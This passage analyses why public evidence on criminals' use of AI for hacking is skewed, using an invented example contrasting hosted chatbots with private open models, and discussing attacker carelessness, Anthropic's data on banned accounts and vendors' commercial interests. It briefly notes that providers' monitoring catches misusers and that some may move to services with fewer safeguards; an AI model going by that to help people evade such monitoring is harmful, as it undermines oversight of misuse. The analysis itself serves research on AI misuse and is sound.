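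An invented example shows how much this can distort the record. Suppose 100 criminals use a hosted chatbot and another 100 use private copies of an open model. The chatbot's developer catches 30 of its users. Investigators who examine victims' networks and seized computers then identify the model in 5% of the remaining cases. The public would hear of about 34 cases involving the hosted chatbot and 5 involving the open model, so open models would appear in only 13% of known cases even though half of the criminals used them.

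Attackers' carelessness also skews the evidence about their skill. AWS learned so much about the attack on the firewalls because the attacker left plans, passwords and victims' data unencrypted on a server that anyone could reach. Researchers recovered the agent sessions from the break-ins at 14 companies in a similar way. Skilled attackers make fewer such mistakes, so beginners probably make up a larger share of the documented cases than of all attacks.

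Trends in a company's own figures are also difficult to interpret. *Can AI Make Anyone a Hacker?* (Raj, 2026) reports on Anthropic's analysis of 832 accounts it had banned for malicious hacking. The share of actors that Anthropic rated medium or high risk rose from 33% to 56% in a year. Criminals may have become more capable with AI, but Anthropic may also have become better at catching the serious ones, or the less serious ones may have moved to services with fewer safeguards.

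The companies that publish these accounts also have a commercial interest in them. Anthropic can present each ban as proof that its monitoring works, CrowdStrike sells protection against the attackers it describes, and AWS recommends several of its own products at the end of its account. That doesn't make the cases false, and AWS stresses how often the attacker failed, which a company that only wanted to frighten customers would not do.

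Evidence of open-model misuse is much better for AI-made sexual images than for hacking, because the images themselves circulate and analysts can often tell how people made them. A break-in leaves traces of what the intruder did, but these often do not show which model, if any, selected the steps. Firm evidence about open models in hacking will therefore have to come largely from seized computers and criminals' own mistakes, and will tend to arrive later than evidence about hosted models.
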